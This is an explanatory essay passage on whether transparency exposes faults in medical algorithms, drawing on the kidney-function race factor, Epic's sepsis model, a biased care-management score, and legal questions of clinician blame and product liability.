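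Anyone could see the race factor in the published formula for estimating kidney function. Students and doctors campaigned against it, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) criticised it along with similar adjustments. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race. The national transplant network later banned race-based estimates and told hospitals to restore the waiting time Black candidates had lost. By March 2024, more than 14,000 Black candidates had received credit, averaging about two years each.

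But the visible factor could not by itself show whether the equation was inaccurate. The factor came from data in which Black participants had better kidney function than others with the same creatinine. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared estimates with direct measurements:

| Equation | Typical error, Black participants | Typical error, other participants |
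|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The errors are medians in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. Removing race widened the gap between the two groups from 3.2 to 7.5, but there were good arguments for the change, since race is a crude social category and an estimate that is too high can delay treatment. People could have this argument because the formula was readable, but they needed measurements and a judgement about fairness to resolve it. The factor had been in print for more than 20 years by then, so visibility alone had not been enough.

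Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a form of logistic regression, so people could in principle have read it, but Epic kept the details proprietary. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold tested, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It would have raised alerts in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

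Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as the company advised customers to do. The two sides had also defined the start of sepsis differently, much as developers have used different definitions of kidney injury. But these objections depended on details that outsiders couldn't easily check.

Publishing the model would probably have helped here. Reporters at the health news site STAT found that its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect sepsis. A doctor reading the list of inputs could have noticed this before any hospital used the model. In 2022, Epic released a revised version that depended less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

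Health systems used scores from the third algorithm to select patients for extra help with complex medical needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared these scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

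The algorithm's fault was using the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. It didn't use race as an input, but Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs each year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A perfectly faithful explanation would have shown that earlier bills, diagnoses and prescriptions contributed to the predicted cost, which looks reasonable. Reading every coefficient might also have revealed nothing wrong. It would have been most useful for an outsider to know what the score predicted. The developer later worked with the researchers on a version that combined cost with health, which reduced one measure of bias by 84% in a national dataset.

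| | Kidney equation | Sepsis model | Care-management score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders read the model? | Yes | No, though it was a simple type | No |
| What exposed the fault? | People reading the formula | A hospital comparing alerts with diagnoses | Researchers comparing scores with patients' health |
| Would explaining single predictions have helped? | Yes, by showing the race factor | Perhaps, by showing the antibiotic orders | Probably not |
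| What changed? | A new equation and restored waiting time | A revised model | A less biased version in tests |

Outcome data exposed two of the three faults, and people also needed measurements to judge the third. Three famous cases can't show how often each way of finding faults works, and they leave out faults that nobody has found. Still, the cases suggest that a regulator who could demand only one thing should usually demand outcome data broken down by type of patient. A readable model is also useful because people can object to a questionable input before it harms anyone.

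### Who gets the blame

An explanation can also be used against the clinician who sees it. If a system displays its reasons and the doctor follows a wrong recommendation, the developer can argue that the doctor could have noticed the error. A lawyer could make this argument about the deliberately biased pneumonia model because its heatmaps contained a clue to the error, even though seeing them helped clinicians regain little of the accuracy they had lost.

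*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase for people who take the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over. The legal rules could encourage this, because the American exemption assumes that clinicians won't rely primarily on the software, and the European right to an explanation puts the duty to explain on the deployer. Alattal and colleagues' working group found that explanations tended to raise clinicians' trust and accuracy, but worried about the legal consequences of relying too much on the AI.

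Doctors may also face blame for ignoring a system. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople to act as jurors in an invented case about a missed brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with 73% when an AI system had detected the bleed and the radiologist had not. Telling the jurors how often the system raised false alarms made them more lenient. A heatmap marking the exact location of the bleed might make them harsher, though the study didn't test this.

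A new EU Product Liability Directive will make claims against developers easier without requiring anyone to explain a network. EU countries must adopt it by 9 December 2026, and it will cover products sold after that date, including software. If a developer fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the patient has shown that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can try to rebut either presumption, but its own relevance map would be weak evidence for the reasons given above.

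No published judgment appears to have depended on a heatmap of a medical scan. The nearest cases have involved rules, records and performance claims. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Lecher (2018) describes a lawsuit over software that Arkansas used to set hours of home care for disabled people. The software sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire, so someone with access could follow its steps. The case revealed that the supplier had used a version that ignored problems related to diabetes. The supplier had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which reduced the hours of many of the people affected. Yet the state judge's reason for blocking the system in 2018 was that officials had not given the public proper notice of the change.

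In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI product summarises hospital patients' records. The state alleged that the company had made misleading claims about the product's accuracy, including a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy figures it advertises.
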